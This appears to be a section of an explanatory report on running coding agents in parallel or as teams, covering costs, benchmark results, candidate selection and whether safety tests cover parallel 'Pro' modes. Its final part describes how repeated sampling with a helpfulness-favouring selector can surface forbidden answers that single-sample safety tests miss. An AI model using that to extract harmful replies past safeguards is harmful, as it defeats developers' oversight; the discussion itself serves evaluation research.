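Only the first of the four differences on web applications was statistically significant. Vals AI ran each setup once. The most expensive team, Opus at maximum effort, cost $122 per application and took nearly three hours at the median. A single Opus agent at medium effort cost $4.08, took 20 minutes and scored 1.7 points lower.

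On ProgramBench, more than half of the largest gain (4.7 points, for GPT-6.1 Sol) came from one task, on which the single agent passed 13% of the tests and the team passed 88%. When Lyu and colleagues compared the setups at equal cost, the single agent did at least as well as the team.

Teams of agents helped more on hard ProgramBench tasks, apparently in part because they checked their work more. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a team gained 8.8 points on 16 hard tasks at nearly four times the cost. A single agent gained 6.7 points for about 50% more money when told in one sentence to explore the original program first. That instruction helped the two later models much less. The team's gain also fell, to 6.0 points with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol, whose single agent already worked longer before stopping.

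Li, Li and colleagues (*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, 2026) ran 354 software tasks with three agents (Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code), each with and without subagents. Allowing subagents multiplied token use by 1.41 to 3.31 and changed the overall share of tasks solved by −11.9 to +2.3 percentage points. It helped most on LoopsBench, which has the longest tasks. On the small bug fixes of SWE-bench Verified, it lowered the share Claude Code solved from 83% to 59%.

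Working in parallel also increased average runtime in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. In one run, Kimi Code gave 20 subagents different commands of a biology program to rebuild, then waited for all of them until its 40 minutes ran out. It never assembled or tested the whole program, which passed 92 of 440 tests. About a third of the failures that Li and colleagues catalogued came from running out of time or stopping subagents too early, so longer limits might have improved the teams' results.

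In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found that teams beat single agents on ProgramBench at three to seven times the cost. A lead agent that wrote the program itself, using helpers only to explore and plan, did as well as one that delegated everything, at half the cost. Wang and colleagues found that their agent teams performed worse with a manager. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored below the average team without a manager, because workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it.

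Lyu and colleagues found that two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average. If single agents vary that much, always choosing the better of two runs would raise the average score by about 3.5 points, at twice the cost. The GPT-5.6 Sol team gained 1.2 points at 3.2 times the cost. But identifying the better run would be hard, because the agents couldn't see the tests that decided their score.

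Li and colleagues found a similar result with Codex. On 100 SWE-bench Verified bugs, it solved 71 with subagents and 71 without, but each setup solved nine bugs that the other did not. Always choosing the correct patch when only one of the two was right would have solved 80 bugs, nine more than either setup alone.

### Whether the practice will spread

The price of an attempt is the most obvious thing that could change. Lyu and colleagues list prices for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna that are about a twentieth of those for Sol. For the cost of one Sol attempt, a developer could run Luna 17 times or more if each attempt used the same number of tokens. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the task, since no selector helps if Luna never succeeds.

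Attempts can also share work. *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes an agent that starts some new attempts from the middle of earlier ones. Reusing this work cut the cost of repeated sampling on SWE-bench Verified by up to 17.4% without lowering the success rate, and the method needed no trained reward model.

Better checks would improve results more than cheaper attempts would. In the Kozuchi and constraint-modelling tests, many tasks already had a good candidate that the selector did not choose. A better selector could succeed on those tasks without generating more candidates.

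Parallel sampling needn't add any waiting as long as the attempts take similar amounts of time, and its supporters also cite this as an advantage over longer reasoning, which always does. But if one attempt in 20 is very slow, a third of requests with eight attempts would include at least one slow attempt. A judge that waits for all of them, as Cursor's did, would then keep the user waiting. Stopping early avoids the delay but gives up some candidates.

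However, models keep getting better at solving tasks in a single attempt, which leaves less for selection to add. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each task, three independent attempts and a perfect check raise that to 94%. If it already solves 95% of tasks, selection can add at most five percentage points. This assumes that people keep giving models the same tasks, but they may well move on to harder ones. On Terminal-Bench 4, the best models of late 2026 still solved many more tasks in five attempts than in one.

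Money spent on extra attempts could instead go towards letting one attempt run longer. In the Vals AI test, raising GPT-6 Sol from medium to maximum effort improved its score by 11.4 points, but it cost about four times as much and took about three times as long. Vals AI didn't try running the medium-effort agent two or three times and keeping the best application, so it's unclear which would have been the better use of the money.

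*WybeCoder* (2026) compares continuing an attempt with starting a new one, for programs that come with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Starting again becomes worthwhile later when an agent is better at building on its own progress. With an ordinary agent working step by step, a second attempt became the better use of the budget after 22 model calls. With a system that broke the problem into smaller goals and kept its partial results, continuing the first attempt remained better for up to 1,200 calls.

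Someone then has to compare the results. In the forum post *Codex Pro suggestion to the product team*, a subscriber describes asking Codex for four versions of each change, then pasting all four into a separate conversation with GPT-5 to find out which best fits the request. The subscriber wanted Codex to do this automatically. On Cursor's forum, another user reported that the versions sometimes had entirely different file names and structures, which made them hard for a person to compare. Reading four patches may take longer than asking for one and then requesting a correction.

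Choosing among several outputs is therefore most promising where a program can check the result and failure has serious consequences, as with a difficult bug or a formal proof. When someone asks a chatbot an everyday question, the first answer is usually adequate, no program can check it, and reading four versions would be a nuisance. Automatic selection would save the user from reading them all, but the tests with judge models give little reason to trust it when no program can check the answer.

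### Whether safety tests cover the parallel setting

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities and harmful replies before releasing it. If they test it with one sample per request but also sell a mode that generates several samples in parallel, the results may not apply to customers who use that mode.

OpenAI regarded GPT-5's safety results as "strong proxies" for those of the Pro setting, since Pro used the same underlying model. It therefore didn't repeat the evaluations with parallel computation. For GPT-5.5, it generally did the same, but tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could materially change a risk or the safeguards needed.

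GPT-5.5 Pro outscored GPT-5.5 on some of those separate tests. On a set of biochemistry tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 31.0%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.3%, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.3%. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge that rarely appears in print, Pro scored 81.7%, experts scored 80%, and GPT-5.5 scored below the experts. Neither result changed OpenAI's decision. The biochemistry gain was well short of the 30-point jump that would have prompted further investigation, and the company already treated GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology and applied the matching safeguards.

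The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had objected to the policy when GPT-5 came out, arguing in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that tests of dangerous capabilities should use the Pro setting whenever time isn't a constraint, because they are meant to find the most the system can do. Later, in *GPT 5.5*, he noted that OpenAI now tested Pro only in particular places, and he doubted that the whole set of tests would detect a new dangerous ability.

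Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, criticised the company for releasing o3-pro, an earlier parallel mode, without a system card. In a comment quoted under *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, he wrote that the term "system card" exists because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". He added that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should have said so. OpenAI did give that explanation in the GPT-5 card, which addresses his complaint about disclosure, but the complaint about testing remains.

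How well an ordinary model's score predicts the performance of a system that makes several attempts in parallel depends on how the test counts success. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave GPT-5.5 a set of expert-level cyber tasks. The model succeeded 66.7% of the time with one attempt and solved 90.5% of the tasks when given five. Reporting only the first figure would understate what a parallel system could do with a good way to check its attempts.

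OpenAI also counts success over many attempts in several of its cyber tests. It made 16 attempts at each hacking challenge and reported pass@12, and it counted a simulated network as breached if any of 16 trials succeeded. To look for the most serious cyber abilities, it also ran GPT-5.5 with large amounts of computation and automatic checks along the way to an exploit. Such tests cover selection among a similar number of attempts, but not necessarily a mode in which agents combine partial results, since a combination can succeed even when every separate attempt fails.

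The rate of harmful replies is harder to predict from single samples, because selection can raise or lower it. If a model gives a forbidden answer to some request 1% of the time, there is a 7.7% chance that at least one of eight candidates contains it. A selector that always prefers the most helpful-looking text would return the forbidden answer in nearly all those cases, making the parallel mode almost eight times as likely to give it as the single model. A selector that prefers refusals would make the parallel mode far safer than the single model. OpenAI has not disclosed how its Pro settings select among outputs, or whether they do, so outsiders cannot tell whether any selection makes harmful replies more or less likely without testing Pro itself.

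Anyone with access to the ordinary model can also build a rough parallel mode by sampling it repeatedly and choosing the best result. Testing only the official Pro setting would miss this, so developers have reason to report coverage over many attempts even when they sell no parallel mode.
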